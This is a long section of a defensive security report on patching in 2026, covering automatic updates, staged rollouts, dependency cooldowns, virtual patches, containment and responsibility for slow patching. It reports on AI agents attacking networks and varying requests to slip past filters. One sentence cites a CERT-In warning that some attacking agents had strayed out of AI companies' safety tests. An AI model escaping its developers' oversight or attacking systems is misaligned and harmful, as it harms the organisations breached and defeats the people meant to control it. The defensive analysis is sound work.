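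## Automatic updates: where to use them and how they fail

Automatic updates can take some of this work off an overloaded team. After Google's November report, Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* (18 November 2026) cited experts as saying that automatic updates help but much of the work falls on companies.

More detailed advice had appeared in the spring, after Anthropic described how well Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws. In *Change your update habits now that Mythos brings new security risks*, a newspaper column for home users, Meredith (2026) recommended automatic updates for iPhones and promptly installing updates for Windows and Chrome. Meredith wrote that waiting for other people to find the bugs in a major update used to make sense but no longer does. Carnegie Mellon University's *Accelerating Vulnerability Discovery with AI*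 gives staff and students similar advice and warns them to expect more unplanned downtime as makers release urgent patches more often. According to Boston University's *What are patches?*, CISA also recommends automatic updates wherever a maker offers them.

Most of this advice is for people who look after their own phones and laptops. Washington University explains the settings for Macs, iPhones and Android phones, but warns in a heading that automatic updating is "only okay for individuals". Organisations have more to lose because one bad update can reach hundreds of their machines.

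### How an automatic update works

1. The device asks the maker's server whether there is a newer version.
2. It downloads the update, usually in the background.
3. It checks the update's digital signature.
4. It installs the new files.
5. The program or the whole device restarts, and the new version starts running.

The maker creates the signature with a secret key, and the device checks it with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the maker's key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the update is safe or works properly, so the device will install a faulty update that the maker has signed, or one from an intruder who has taken control of the maker's release process. Both main objections to automatic updating start from this weakness.

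Automatic updates can also be slow. Makers often offer an update to a small share of devices first and to the rest over the following days. Meredith recommends turning on the Windows setting "Get the latest updates as soon as they're available". Meredith also tells iPhone owners to check for updates by hand and to keep 15 to 20 gigabytes free, because an update can't install on a full phone. The first tip in Stay Safe Online's *Why You Should Update Software for Security and How to Do It* is to avoid relying only on automatic updates.

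Waiting for users to restart can take longer than any other step in patching. Chrome has downloaded its updates silently since 2008, but a new version takes effect only when the browser restarts. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) estimates that Google staff need one or two days to assess, fix, test and release a patch, and says the wait for users to restart may be a significant part of the remaining risk. Google is moving Chrome to weekly security releases and testing a twice-weekly schedule.

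Suppose Chrome's programmers finish a fix at a random time, and a user restarts the browser once a week, also at a random time. With weekly releases, the user waits an average of 3.5 days for the release and another 3.5 days for the restart, or seven days in total. Two releases a week would reduce the total to 5.25 days. Restarting every day would save more time, reducing the total to four days even with weekly releases.

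Google is working on ways to replace parts of Chrome while it runs. On Macs, Chrome 150 already restarts itself if an update is waiting and no windows are open.

Some devices never get the patch. Bits of Freedom's *12 much needed updates for security updates* (2018) criticized the many internet-connected gadgets that had no way to receive security updates. Phones and computers also stop getting patches when their makers end support. Automatic updating may still be on, and the device may report that it is up to date because there is nothing newer to install.

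### How much time automatic updating saves

There is little direct evidence on how much automatic updates speed up patching. In *Protect The Shire* (June 2026), WordPress co-founder Matt Mullenweg wrote that over half of all WordPress sites had moved to version 7.0 within two weeks, after years of work to make upgrades automatic. The median site therefore upgraded within two weeks, while organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix known-exploited flaws in 2025. The comparison is crude because a website is one installation and an organisation may have to patch thousands. Mullenweg's figure also covers a major new version rather than an urgent patch, and it includes sites whose owners updated by hand.

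*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 study by Mirhosseini and Parnin of updates to software libraries, the ready-made code that programmers build into their own programs. The 2017 study found that projects with a tool that automatically proposed updates made them 1.6 times as often as projects without any notification tool, but programmers accepted only about a third of the proposals. Teams that choose such a tool may also be more careful to begin with, so the tool may not account for the whole difference.

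Updating 1.6 times as often doesn't necessarily mean installing a given patch sooner, and many "automatic" updates still wait for a person to accept them. Tanaka and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which other software projects accepted only 8 per cent of the updates proposed by Dependabot, GitHub's updating tool.

The evidence suggests that automatic updating helps, but not that it reliably installs patches within a day. An organisation with a one-day deadline has to measure its own installation times.

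### Which systems should update themselves

The growing number of patches strengthens the case for automatic updates. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. No organisation could review each of those fixes before installing it. Quintin and McKinney (2026) noted in *Computer Security Is About to Get a Lot Worse* that flaws serious enough to threaten the whole internet used to appear every few years, but several appeared in the second half of October alone.

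| System | Suitable setting |
|---|---|
| Phones, browsers and home computers | Fully automatic, with prompt restarts |
| Office computers | Automatic in stages, with a deadline for restarting |
| WordPress and its plugins | Automatic, with urgent plugin fixes installed by hand |
| Servers | Automatic security patches in stages, with planned restarts |
| Industrial and medical equipment | Manual, after testing |
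| Software libraries | Automatic proposals after a few days' wait, but no wait for security fixes |

On office computers, the main problem is that people keep putting off the restart. Google recommends a Chrome policy that starts with a reminder and ends with a forced restart. Google also offers a slower release channel for highly sensitive environments where staff must vet every change.

Servers can install security patches automatically overnight. In *Patch Fast, Pull Slow*, Zujkowski (2026) describes doing this on a set of Linux servers at home, limiting automatic updates to security patches so that other changes don't arrive with them. A company with customers would need to update in stages. It also has to plan restarts, because a new kernel normally takes effect only after a restart.

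*Turn on auto updates everywhere* makes an exception for medical and industrial systems. Turning off automatic updates on a hospital scanner makes sense only if somebody tests and installs its patches instead.

### A staged rollout in 24 hours

A staged rollout like the one suggested earlier for 40 servers also works on a larger scale. Suppose an organisation has 2,000 office computers and starts the rollout an hour after the maker releases a patch.

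| Hours after release | Computers added | Total patched | Time to watch before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 3 hours |
| 4 | 180 | 200 | 4 hours |
| 8 | 800 | 1,000 | 8 hours |
| 16 | 1,000 | 2,000 | – |

This leaves eight hours for computers that were switched off or failed to install the patch.

Staff should agree in advance on what will stop the rollout. These conditions would suit the example:

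- A computer doesn't start after the update.
- More than 5 per cent of a group hasn't reported back within an hour of restarting.
- An essential program, such as payroll, fails a short test.
- The help desk gets twice its usual number of calls.

The size of each group determines which faults the staff are likely to see. If a fault affects a share p of all computers, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen computers has it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

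| Computers with the fault | Chance of seeing it among 20 | Among 200 | Among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 63% |

Twenty computers are enough to catch a widespread fault but not a rare one. The formula also assumes that staff choose the computers at random. If they test the patch only on the IT department's new laptops, they will miss faults specific to the old desktops in accounts. For a first group of 20, it is better to include every common model and department than to choose at random.

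If a stop condition is met, staff need a way to roll back the affected machines to the previous version. They should practise this beforehand, because some updates change stored data in ways that the old version can't read. Rolling back also restores the vulnerability, so staff may have to restrict access to those machines until a corrected patch arrives.

Each stage should start automatically unless someone stops it. If every stage needed a manager's approval, a patch released on a Friday afternoon might reach only 20 computers before Monday.

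The added risk from this caution depends on how quickly an attacker can build an exploit. If it takes 24 hours, no computer is exposed. If it takes 30 minutes, each computer is exposed for an average of 11 hours, compared with half an hour if staff had patched all 2,000 at the one-hour mark. This risk is reasonable for office computers that outsiders can't reach directly. For internet-facing servers, or when attacks have already begun, staff should shorten the stages to an hour or less.

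### Faulty updates

The best-known argument against automatic updating is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a faulty file for its Windows security program. The file crashed about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start normally, so staff had to repair them one by one.

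The file contained settings for detecting attacks, not a patch, but a bad patch could do the same damage. CrowdStrike had sent it to all its customers at once. Even customers who had chosen to run an older version of the program received it, because that choice didn't apply to this kind of update. In the 24-hour rollout above, only the first 20 computers would have received the file before CrowdStrike withdrew it. The failure is therefore a much stronger reason to stagger automatic updates than to stop using them. Administrators also need to find out which updates their settings don't cover.

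A staged rollout doesn't catch every defect. On 12 November 2026, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services failed in 74 countries and territories. Spiker (2026) reported in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* that Microsoft traced the failure to a change it had begun rolling out in July, which had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft called the defect "latent", according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*. The defect caused the outage only when traffic rose while server capacity was reduced. At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of the servers in an important network gateway had stopped responding.

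Microsoft's tests missed the defect because its laboratories used a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines than the newer ones on which the problem was worst. Customers couldn't have avoided it by delaying an update, because the change was to Microsoft's own service. An organisation that watches each update for a month before installing it would still miss a fault like this, and would leave known vulnerabilities open while it waited. It would do better to prepare for an outage, for example by arranging another way for staff to communicate.

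For most office computers and websites, the risk of a bad update is easier to accept than that of a late patch. Staff usually notice quickly when an update breaks something and can roll it back, whereas an intruder may stay hidden for weeks, and nobody can take back stolen data. The risk of a bad update is harder to accept on a machine that keeps a patient alive.

### Malicious updates

Attackers can also use the update system itself. In April 2026, attackers got into more than 20,000 WordPress sites through malicious code in 31 plugins, according to HostingAdvice's *WordPress Adds AI Plugin Reviews, Slowing Auto-Updates by 24 Hours*. Earlier that month, a malicious update to a paid plugin with more than 800,000 active installations went out for six hours before anyone noticed. Search Engine Journal describes another route, in which the owners of some good plugins sold them to a buyer without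 knowing the buyer's intent was malicious.

Software libraries are especially exposed to malicious updates because programmers download them from public registries such as npm, the main one for JavaScript, where a new version is usually available to everyone within seconds. In March 2026, someone used a compromised npm account to publish malicious versions of the popular library Axios that installed a program for remotely controlling the victim's computer. InfoQ (2026) reported on malicious versions that stayed on npm for only about two hours, long enough for automatic tools to find them and propose them to programmers.

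Because these attacks usually come to light quickly, many programmers now wait before installing a new version, a practice known as a cooldown. William Woodruff, whose argument for cooldowns Willison (2025) helped to publicise, looked at ten such attacks. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that eight of them had a window of under a week, so a seven-day wait would have blocked most of them. Datadog Security Labs found that even a one-day wait would have stopped the malicious Axios versions from spreading, and *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn* (mcollina) notes that most malicious versions disappear within hours.

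Waits were uncommon until recently. Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot and found that only 135 had set one between July 2025 and April 2026. Of the general delays still in use at the end of that period, 64 per cent were seven days. Projects may have chosen that length more because of their checking tools than because of evidence. Warnings from such tools prompted 43 of the 75 projects that adopted a wait purely for security, and one tool, zizmor, treats anything under seven days as too short by default.

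In July 2026, GitHub made a three-day wait the default for Dependabot version updates (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Other companies have chosen very different periods. Nesbitt lists a fixed 21 days for updates proposed by the security company Snyk, but only two hours for extensions to Microsoft's code editor, VS Code. Two hours would have been enough to avoid at least one attack in 2026, a backdoor in a VS Code extension that lasted 18 minutes (Schneider, *Dependency cooldowns*).

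That extension came from a verified publisher, so a familiar name is poor protection. VS Code still lets extensions from Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI skip the wait. Schneider says the same campaign also compromised one of Microsoft's Python libraries.

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that people who wait rely on others to install the bad version first and get hacked. If everyone waited a week, there would be fewer victims to raise the alarm. The objection is only partly right, because researchers and automatic scanners can examine a new version without installing it in a real project, and Paterson acknowledges that the scanners are getting very good. Waiting therefore works as long as someone examines new versions during the wait.

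Paterson would prefer the registry to hold every new version for a few days while scanners check it, so that everyone gets the same protection. Debian, a version of Linux, already makes new software wait two to ten days before moving it from the "unstable" collection to "testing".

In June 2026, WordPress adopted a similar delay, holding each new plugin version for up to 24 hours while an AI-assisted system reviewed it before releasing it as an automatic update. The hold had been optional since August 2025, and webhosting.today (2026) reports that it now applies by default to more than 61,000 plugins in the official directory. The hold might not have stopped the malicious update to the paid plugin, because makers often deliver paid plugins from their own servers.

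The security company Patchstack tracked 114 plugin and theme releases in June and early July and found that automatic updates were held for a median of 24.4 hours. WordPress later shortened the hold to six hours. Patchstack's main complaint is that security fixes have to wait like any other release, even though anyone can download the new version almost immediately. An attacker can compare the old and new versions while sites that rely on automatic updates are still waiting. If the exploit takes 30 minutes to build, a 24.4-hour hold leaves those sites exposed for almost 24 hours, and a six-hour hold for five and a half.

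Patchstack sells protection for WordPress sites, so it has an interest in pointing out such gaps, but the problem is real, especially since exploit_agent was examining a WordPress plugin. Until WordPress lets security fixes skip the hold, site owners should install urgent ones by hand.

### Letting security fixes through

According to the blogger snarfed (2026), some experts now tell programmers to wait at least a week before installing an update in case it is malicious, while others tell them to patch immediately because AI can build an exploit within hours.

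Zujkowski treats security patches and new library versions differently. An operating system patch comes from a known vendor with its own security team and signing key, so it should be installed quickly. A new library version may come from a single volunteer whose account has been stolen, and there is usually no urgent reason to install it. Zujkowski therefore waits seven days before installing ordinary library updates, but immediately installs those that fix a published vulnerability.

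Dependabot works the same way. Its three-day wait applies only to ordinary updates, and it proposes security updates immediately. If an exploit appears 30 minutes after a fix, a team that accepts the security update within the hour is exposed for at most half an hour, but one that applies the three-day wait to everything is exposed for almost three days.

The exemption depends on somebody publishing a security advisory, a notice that identifies the flaw and the versions affected. Without one, the tool can't recognise that a new version contains a security fix, so it delays it like any other update. This may be common, since in the study of open-source fixes described earlier, the code was public a median of 18 days before the flaw appeared in the CVE catalogue. A team that waits three or seven days would normally still get the fix before the catalogue entry, but an attacker who reads the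 code could exploit the flaw during the wait. For the few libraries that handle logins or data from strangers, a programmer should read the release notes on the day a new version comes out.

An attacker who has stolen a maintainer's account can also create a sense of urgency by labeling a malicious version "critical security fix". Before manually skipping the waiting period, a programmer should look for an advisory from a source the maintainer doesn't control, and compare the old and new code.

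Two tools with different waiting rules can also conflict. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* (2026) describes a project in which Dependabot proposed updates but pnpm, the program that installs the libraries, rejected them. The updated library needed another library that had come out less than a day earlier, which was too new for pnpm's default one-day wait. Nesbitt reports that Dependabot now tells pnpm to ignore the wait for security updates, but other combinations of tools may still block an urgent fix. A team can test for this by adding an old library with a known flaw to a practice project and checking that the update arrives at once and installs.

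## Protecting systems that cannot be patched in time

Even an organisation that installs every security patch immediately will sometimes be exposed because no patch exists yet. An exploit may appear before the patch, as it did at PaperCut, or details of a flaw may become public early. In spring 2026, researchers at the security firm Theori used an AI tool to find Copy Fail in about an hour. The flaw gives attackers full control of Linux machines, and eWeek reported that exploit details became public before all versions of Linux had a patch. Other organisations can't use an available patch because it breaks a program they depend on or doesn't cover their old version.

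CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) advises organisations that can't patch a system immediately to consider removing it or using compensating controls, measures that reduce the risk while the flaw remains. By November, the agency had responded to many US incidents in which attackers used AI-driven tools. Like GTIG, it found that the tools speed up familiar attacks rather than introduce new ones.

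### Five ways to protect an unpatched server

The most effective measures come first. The times are rough estimates for a team that has prepared.

| Measure | Time needed | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the system off the internet | Minutes | Outside users lose the service | A second connection stays open, or an intruder is already inside |
| Restrict who can reach it | An hour to a day | Some users lose access, and others need an extra login | An attacker steals an approved user's login |
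| Disable the vulnerable function | Minutes to hours | Users lose that function | Attackers can reach the flaw another way |
| Apply a virtual patch | Hours to days | Staff have to maintain it, and it blocks some legitimate requests | The attack takes a form the filter doesn't recognise |
| Watch the system closely | Hours | Somebody has to be on duty day and night | The attacker finishes before anyone responds |

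Taking a server off the internet works whatever the flaw is, so staff can do it before they understand the problem. They should disconnect the server but leave it running, because some evidence of a break-in exists only in its memory. They should also block traffic in both directions, since some intruders leave behind a program that contacts them from inside the network.

Finding every connection is the hard part. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warns that ARTEX, one of the tools in the CISA alert, is good at finding neglected systems such as supplier portals and the servers behind mobile apps. A company might close its website and forget that its app reaches the same server by another address.

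Restricting access usually means making users connect through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that requires a login. This stops outsiders from reaching the flaw unless they have a working login. The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX got into networks with stolen VPN settings and leaked passwords, so the VPN should require a second proof of identity that an attacker can't obtain by phishing. The VPN device also needs prompt patching, because attackers often target equipment at the edge of a network.

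Disabling the vulnerable function can be better than either of these if the software's maker confirms that doing so removes the danger. An online shop, for example, could switch off a faulty review plugin and keep selling. But an administrator who has to guess which function is vulnerable may disable the wrong one, and a later update or restart may turn the vulnerable function back on.

### Why a filter can miss an attack

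A virtual patch is a filter that sits in front of a system and blocks attempts to exploit an unpatched flaw in it. It often runs on a firewall or a reverse proxy, which is a server that receives requests for another server and forwards the acceptable ones. A virtual patch doesn't change the vulnerable program, so it is useful when the real patch would break something.

Suppose someone publishes an exploit for the toy program that copies visitors' names into a space for 20 characters. The exploit uses one particular long name, so an administrator writes a filter to block that name. The filter stops the published exploit, but any other long name would do the same damage. A filter that blocks every name longer than 20 characters is better because it addresses the flaw instead of one exploit.

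Even the better filter may not be enough, because it checks the name as it arrives, and the program may convert the name into another form before copying it. The program may also accept names through an import tool whose traffic doesn't pass through the filter. To cover every case, the administrator would need to know how the program handles its input, which the maker usually knows much better than a customer does. The maker can also miss something, as PaperCut did with its first patch.

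A strict filter also blocks legitimate users. The 20-character rule would reject anyone with a long double-barrelled name, even in a part of the program that handles long names safely. Administrators can reduce such errors by first running the filter in a mode that only records what it would block, but the server remains unprotected during the trial.

AI agents may make narrow filters less useful. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a public warning dated 5 December, lists the rapid modification of failed requests as a typical sign of an agent. ("Super intelligence" is the term US agencies now use for AI.) An agent can keep trying variations with little effort, whereas a person might move on to an easier target after one failure. A series of blocked requests should therefore alert somebody, since the next variation may get through.

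### Limiting the damage after a break-in

All five measures can fail, so the owner should also limit what an intruder could do from the server. These limits take weeks to set up properly, but they protect against flaws that nobody knows about yet.

Separate networks keep an intruder from moving freely between machines. A print server, for example, does not need to connect to the payroll database, so a firewall between them can block the connection. The FBI advises organisations to make the controls for cloud services, network equipment and backups accessible only from trusted networks.

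Programs should also have as few privileges as possible. If the print program runs under an account that can manage only printers, an attacker who takes over the program gets only those rights at first. The FBI warns that AI-driven attacks quickly combine several small configuration mistakes to gain administrative control. It recommends first fixing the mistakes that could lead an attacker to critical systems, even if each looks minor.

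Credentials, such as passwords and the keys that programs use to log in to each other, need particular protection. An intruder who steals them, as the PaperCut attacker did, can still use them after the owner fixes the flaw. The FBI recommends replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived ones that allow only a specific task. A stolen key that expires after an hour is useless the next day, unless the intruder can still get into the server and take a new one.

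Backups let an organisation restore data that an intruder has deleted or encrypted, though they can't undo a theft. Backups need their own logins, because an intruder with the server's credentials could otherwise delete them too. Intruders can also get in through backup services. The FBI linked ARTEX to a compromise of ConnectWise Cloud Backup customers that gave access to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts. Staff should regularly restore a backup to a separate machine to find out whether it works and how long it takes. They also need backups from before the break-in, since more recent ones may contain the intruder's tools.

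### Checking for intruders after a late patch

An owner who patches after attacks have begun also has to check for intruders, because the patch doesn't remove them. The check should start from the earliest known attack, not from the patch's release. For PaperCut that means 26 August, the day before the first patch. If nobody knows when the attacks began, staff should go back as far as their logs allow. The FBI's findings from ARTEX intrusions suggest what to look for:

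- Webshells and other new files on web servers
- Remote-control programs, including on internal database servers
- New accounts, especially administrators, and unexplained password resets
- New login keys, or credentials added to an existing application
- Connections to unfamiliar outside addresses

Defenders who find one intruder's tools still need to look for others, because some criminals break into networks and pass the access on to other groups. Binary Defense's *Attackers Went Agentic First* cites Mandiant figures showing that the median time from break-in to handover fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's software in advance, so a server may contain tools from both.

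A system with no webshells may still have been compromised. The operator of exploit_agent had a script for deleting rivals' webshells, so a later intruder may have removed an earlier intruder's traces.

The order of the work also matters. In July 2026, attackers were exploiting three flaws in Microsoft SharePoint. According to Ankura, CISA told organisations to install the patches, check that they had installed correctly and look for signs of a break-in before replacing the servers' machine keys. A SharePoint server uses these secret keys to recognise data it issued, so someone who has copied them can forge such data even after the patch. If staff replace the keys while an intruder is still inside, the intruder can copy the new ones.

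Nearly 10,000 SharePoint servers were exposed to the internet at the time, and more than 800 of them still lacked patches for two of the flaws. The other 9,000 or so counted as patched, but that figure doesn't measure how many were breached before they were patched.

If the check finds an intruder, staff should disconnect the server, save a copy for investigators and rebuild it from clean software. They also need to replace every credential the server held. If the logs are missing or cover too short a period, rebuilding an important server may still be the safest choice.

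### Detecting AI-driven attacks

Attackers' AI tools still leave many traces. GTIG expects the tools to become stealthier as AI models improve, and some traces will probably disappear sooner than others.

Names and labels are the most fragile signs of an attack. ARTEX sometimes puts its own name in the text that a program sends to identify itself to a website. The FBI warns that attackers may change this text after their initial exploration, and may include reassuring words such as "authorized". Staff shouldn't trust traffic just because it is labelled as a security test. The FBI also published a list of internet addresses used in attacks, but advises organisations to investigate before blocking them, because an address rented from a cloud company may later be used by somebody harmless.

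The agents' writing style is another clue. *Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts* (Trent, 2026) describes JadePuffer, a ransomware operation in which the agent's code contained long comments explaining why it had chosen certain databases. Human attackers rarely write such comments, but honest programmers also use AI to write scripts, so the comments are only a reason to look closer. Investigators also tend to find them after the break-in, when it may be too late to stop the attack.

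Behaviour is harder to disguise. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) reports that agents used standard tools but left distinctive traces in the way they operated. During one ARTEX intrusion, for example, the agent looked up more than 110,000 entries in the victim's directory of users and computers. Even spread over a week, that would be about 11 lookups a minute, day and night, far more than an ordinary employee needs. However, a more capable agent might need only a few hundred lookups, which would be much harder to notice.

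An agent can also slow down to blend in with normal activity, but that gives defenders more time to respond.

According to ThreatRoundup's *CISA* (2026), a summary of the agency's alert, organisations should set up alerts for sudden bursts of activity, security tools being switched off and connections a system doesn't normally make. They should also keep logs in a central place where an intruder can't alter them.

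Detecting an attack helps only if someone can respond in time. An analyst who takes half an hour to reach an alert is too late to stop an attack that takes seven minutes. The FBI reports that some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and some PaperCut victims lost control of their networks within minutes.

### What automated defence has achieved

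The FBI therefore recommends automating the first steps of containment, such as cancelling stolen credentials and isolating affected machines, and having staff review those steps afterwards. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) covers similar guidance from CISA. The case for automatic containment is strong, but it is based more on the speed of attacks than on measurements of how well the defences work.

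The best independent evidence comes from the FBI's account of ARTEX. Attackers tried several ways of reaching domain controllers, but endpoint protection, software on each computer that automatically stops suspicious activity, blocked the attempts. Not all such software relies on AI. The FBI gives no success rate. It also found that the attackers' agents looked for Windows machines without one specific protection program, so an organisation that leaves a few machines unprotected may give attackers a route.

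SOFX's *Google AI agent flags first criminal AI built zero day* reports that Google's AI agent Big Sleep helped detect an exploit that a criminal group had built with AI. This is Google's one case from outside the laboratory, but the account comes from Google itself, and "helped" could mean anything from providing a minor clue to discovering the exploit. The case also involves finding an exploit, so it doesn't show whether AI can remove an intruder from a network.

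Google provides less evidence for its claims about its products. Google Cloud describes an agent that writes new detection rules and tests them against synthetic events, which are simulated signs of an attack. Such a test can show that a rule detects the activity its designers expected, but not how often it would catch a real attacker who does something else or raise a false alarm.

Other companies make bolder claims. The Hacker News' *Agentic Attacks Arrived Over a Year Ago. Your Remediation Hasn't Caught Up* (2026), an article promoting a product from the security company Check Point, describes a hospital that cut its average time to fix a problem to 0.87 hours (about 52 minutes). It also reports that no attack bypassed the hospital's intrusion prevention system, which filters out attacks much as a virtual patch does. Check Point measured the repair time itself, and one hospital can't show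 what other customers should expect. The absence of bypasses is even harder to interpret, because the filter may have stopped every attack, few attackers may have tried, or some may have got through unnoticed.

False alarms matter more when a machine acts on them without asking. Suppose an organisation has 2,000 computers and its automatic system wrongly isolates one computer in 10,000 each day. That makes 73 mistakes a year:

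2,000 × 365 ÷ 10,000 = 73

If the organisation has two real intrusions a year, nearly all the isolated computers will not have been compromised. This is acceptable for office laptops, because staff can reconnect each one within minutes. For a server that runs hospital equipment, where mistaken isolation is not acceptable, the system should instead alert a person who is always on duty. A buyer should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate as well as the detection rate, preferably from a trial on the buyer's own network.

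### One server, five days without a patch

A wholesaler takes orders through a website on a single server. At 9 a.m. on Monday, the software's maker releases a patch for a flaw that gives strangers full control. A test shows that the patch breaks the connection to the stock system, and the stock system's supplier can't fix this until 9 a.m. on Saturday, 120 hours after the release.

| Hours after release | What to do |
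|---|---|
| 0–1 | Confirm that the server runs the affected version. Disconnect it from the internet, leave it running and ask customers to order by phone. |
| 1–4 | Save the logs and a copy of the server. Test the patch on a separate machine and start checking for intruders. |
| 4–8 | If the check finds nothing, disable the vulnerable function if possible. Reopen the site to regular customers through a VPN. |
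| 8–24 | Add a virtual patch and block outgoing connections the server doesn't need. Replace its credentials with more limited ones and test a backup. |
| 24–120 | Watch for alerts and read the maker's notices every day. Update the filter if a new form of the attack appears. Disconnect the server again at any sign of a break-in. |
| 120 | Install the patch and confirm that the new version is running. Check for intruders again, then lift the restrictions one at a time. |

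The first hour matters most because anyone can still reach the server. If an exploit is ready 30 minutes after the release, strangers can use it for half an hour before staff disconnect the server, compared with 119.5 hours if the site stayed open. With an exploit that takes 24 hours to build, the figures are zero and 96 hours. Disconnecting the server doesn't change the exposure window as defined earlier, because the server remains unpatched, but far fewer people can reach it. Staff still need to check for intruders who may have got in during the half-hour.

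Reopening through a VPN is a compromise between cost and risk. Suppose the wholesaler loses £2,000 for each day offline and a break-in would cost £400,000. Staying offline for all five days costs £10,000. If the VPN brings back 70 per cent of the business after the first day, the wholesaler loses £2,000 that day and £600 on each of the other four, or £4,400 in total. Staying offline costs £5,600 more, which is worth paying only if it lowers the chance of a break-in by at least 1.4 percentage points (5,600 ÷ 400,000) compared with using the VPN.

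Nobody can calculate that chance precisely, but some facts should change the decision. If customers share passwords or the VPN can't require a second proof of identity, the server should stay offline. If only a few long-standing customers need access and the maker confirms that disabling one function removes the danger, reopening is easier to justify. A wholesaler with nobody on duty at night can also disconnect the server outside working hours. If the working day is nine hours, an attacker with a stolen login can use it only during those hours, when somebody is there to see the alert.

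## Who is responsible when a patch exists but is not installed

The wholesaler's server went unpatched for five days because the stock system's supplier wasn't ready. The customers who ordered through the website had no say in the delay, although a break-in could have exposed their details too.

That difference in control is the main argument that much of the work falls on companies, a view Hindustan Times attributed to experts in November. Only the company that runs a server, or a contractor it hires, can install patches on it. A patient who keeps their phone updated can still have medical records stolen from a clinic's outdated server.

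The argument matters most if attackers use flaws that already have patches. John Hultquist's remark that they still go after "known, unfixed issues" suggests that they do, as does an October warning about AI agents from India's CERT-In. According to Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026), criminals ran some of the agents and others had strayed out of AI companies' safety tests, but both kinds exploited old, well-known security gaps. However, "issues" and "gaps" can also mean weak passwords or careless settings, which patches don't fix.

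Hultquist was describing attacks, while Google's September study counts flaws. The study's finding that zero-days made up roughly three-fifths of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in the first eight months of 2026 therefore doesn't necessarily contradict him. For example, the two PaperCut flaws would count as zero-days, yet attackers hit nearly all the known victims after the first patch came out.

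### How long organisations take

The credit-rating agency Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws known to be under attack, only 20 days less than the 107 days for other flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The security firm Rapid7 found that 71 per cent of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

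Moody's used data from February 2026 on flaws disclosed over the previous two years, so its figures predate the record patch releases of the summer and autumn. The agency acknowledged that patching times may have changed since then.

Verizon's much better median of 43 days probably covers only completed fixes. *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026) gives the same completion rate that CISA officials cited. If 100 organisations have a flaw and 26 eventually fix it, half of them within 43 days, then only 13 of the 100 have fixed it by day 43. The median can even improve when slow organisations give up, because it leaves out unfinished fixes.

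*Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 86 to 97 per cent of the serious flaws still open were more than 90 days old, in data from 1,293 firms collected by the security company Detectify. This doesn't necessarily mean that the firms are slow to fix most flaws. A firm that finds 100 serious flaws a month, fixes 95 immediately and never fixes the other five would have 180 open flaws after three years, and 165 of them, or 92 per cent, would be more than three months old. The unfixed flaws would be a real problem, even though the firm fixes most flaws immediately.

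Paying another company to run your systems doesn't guarantee prompt patching. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, surveyed IT service management providers and found that 45 per cent had taken more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. Zorz (2026), in *EU cyber scores look healthy*, adds that 43 per cent had gone a full year without a cybersecurity assessment. One slow provider can leave all its customers exposed, and they may believe that hiring it solved the problem.

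Some of the delay comes from treating a request for a fix as if it were the fix. *Vicarius finds 79% hit by known vulnerability incidents* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a survey of 300 IT and security staff for the software company Vicarius, in which 75 per cent of responses to critical vulnerabilities ended in an administrative step such as opening a ticket. Vicarius has a commercial interest in this finding. A ticket may well lead to a fix a day later, but a manager who counts tickets won't know whether it did.

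These figures show that many organisations are slow to install patches, including patches for flaws that attackers are using. They don't separate owners who neglected a patch from those who had good reason not to install it.

### What software makers control

Operators have to install patches because makers shipped flawed software. Microsoft's four monthly releases from July to October 2026 fixed about 3,600 vulnerabilities. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) points out that the industry spent decades assuming customers would have time to decide which patches to install first, and that they may now have only hours. If 10,000 organisations each spend an hour testing and installing a fix, that takes 10,000 hours in total. The maker could spend hundreds of hours preventing the flaw and society would still save time overall.

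Software makers also decide what a patch contains. If they bundle a security fix with new features, customers have to test and install both to get the fix. PaperCut's early patches broke a login method, so a cautious customer had some reason to hold them back.

Makers no longer support some products that are still in use. Almost half of the PaperCut installations that Huntress tracks ran versions that never received a patch. The owners could have upgraded before the attacks, and PaperCut could have patched older versions. How much blame each deserves depends largely on whether the maker gave clear notice of when support would end and how much an upgrade would have cost.

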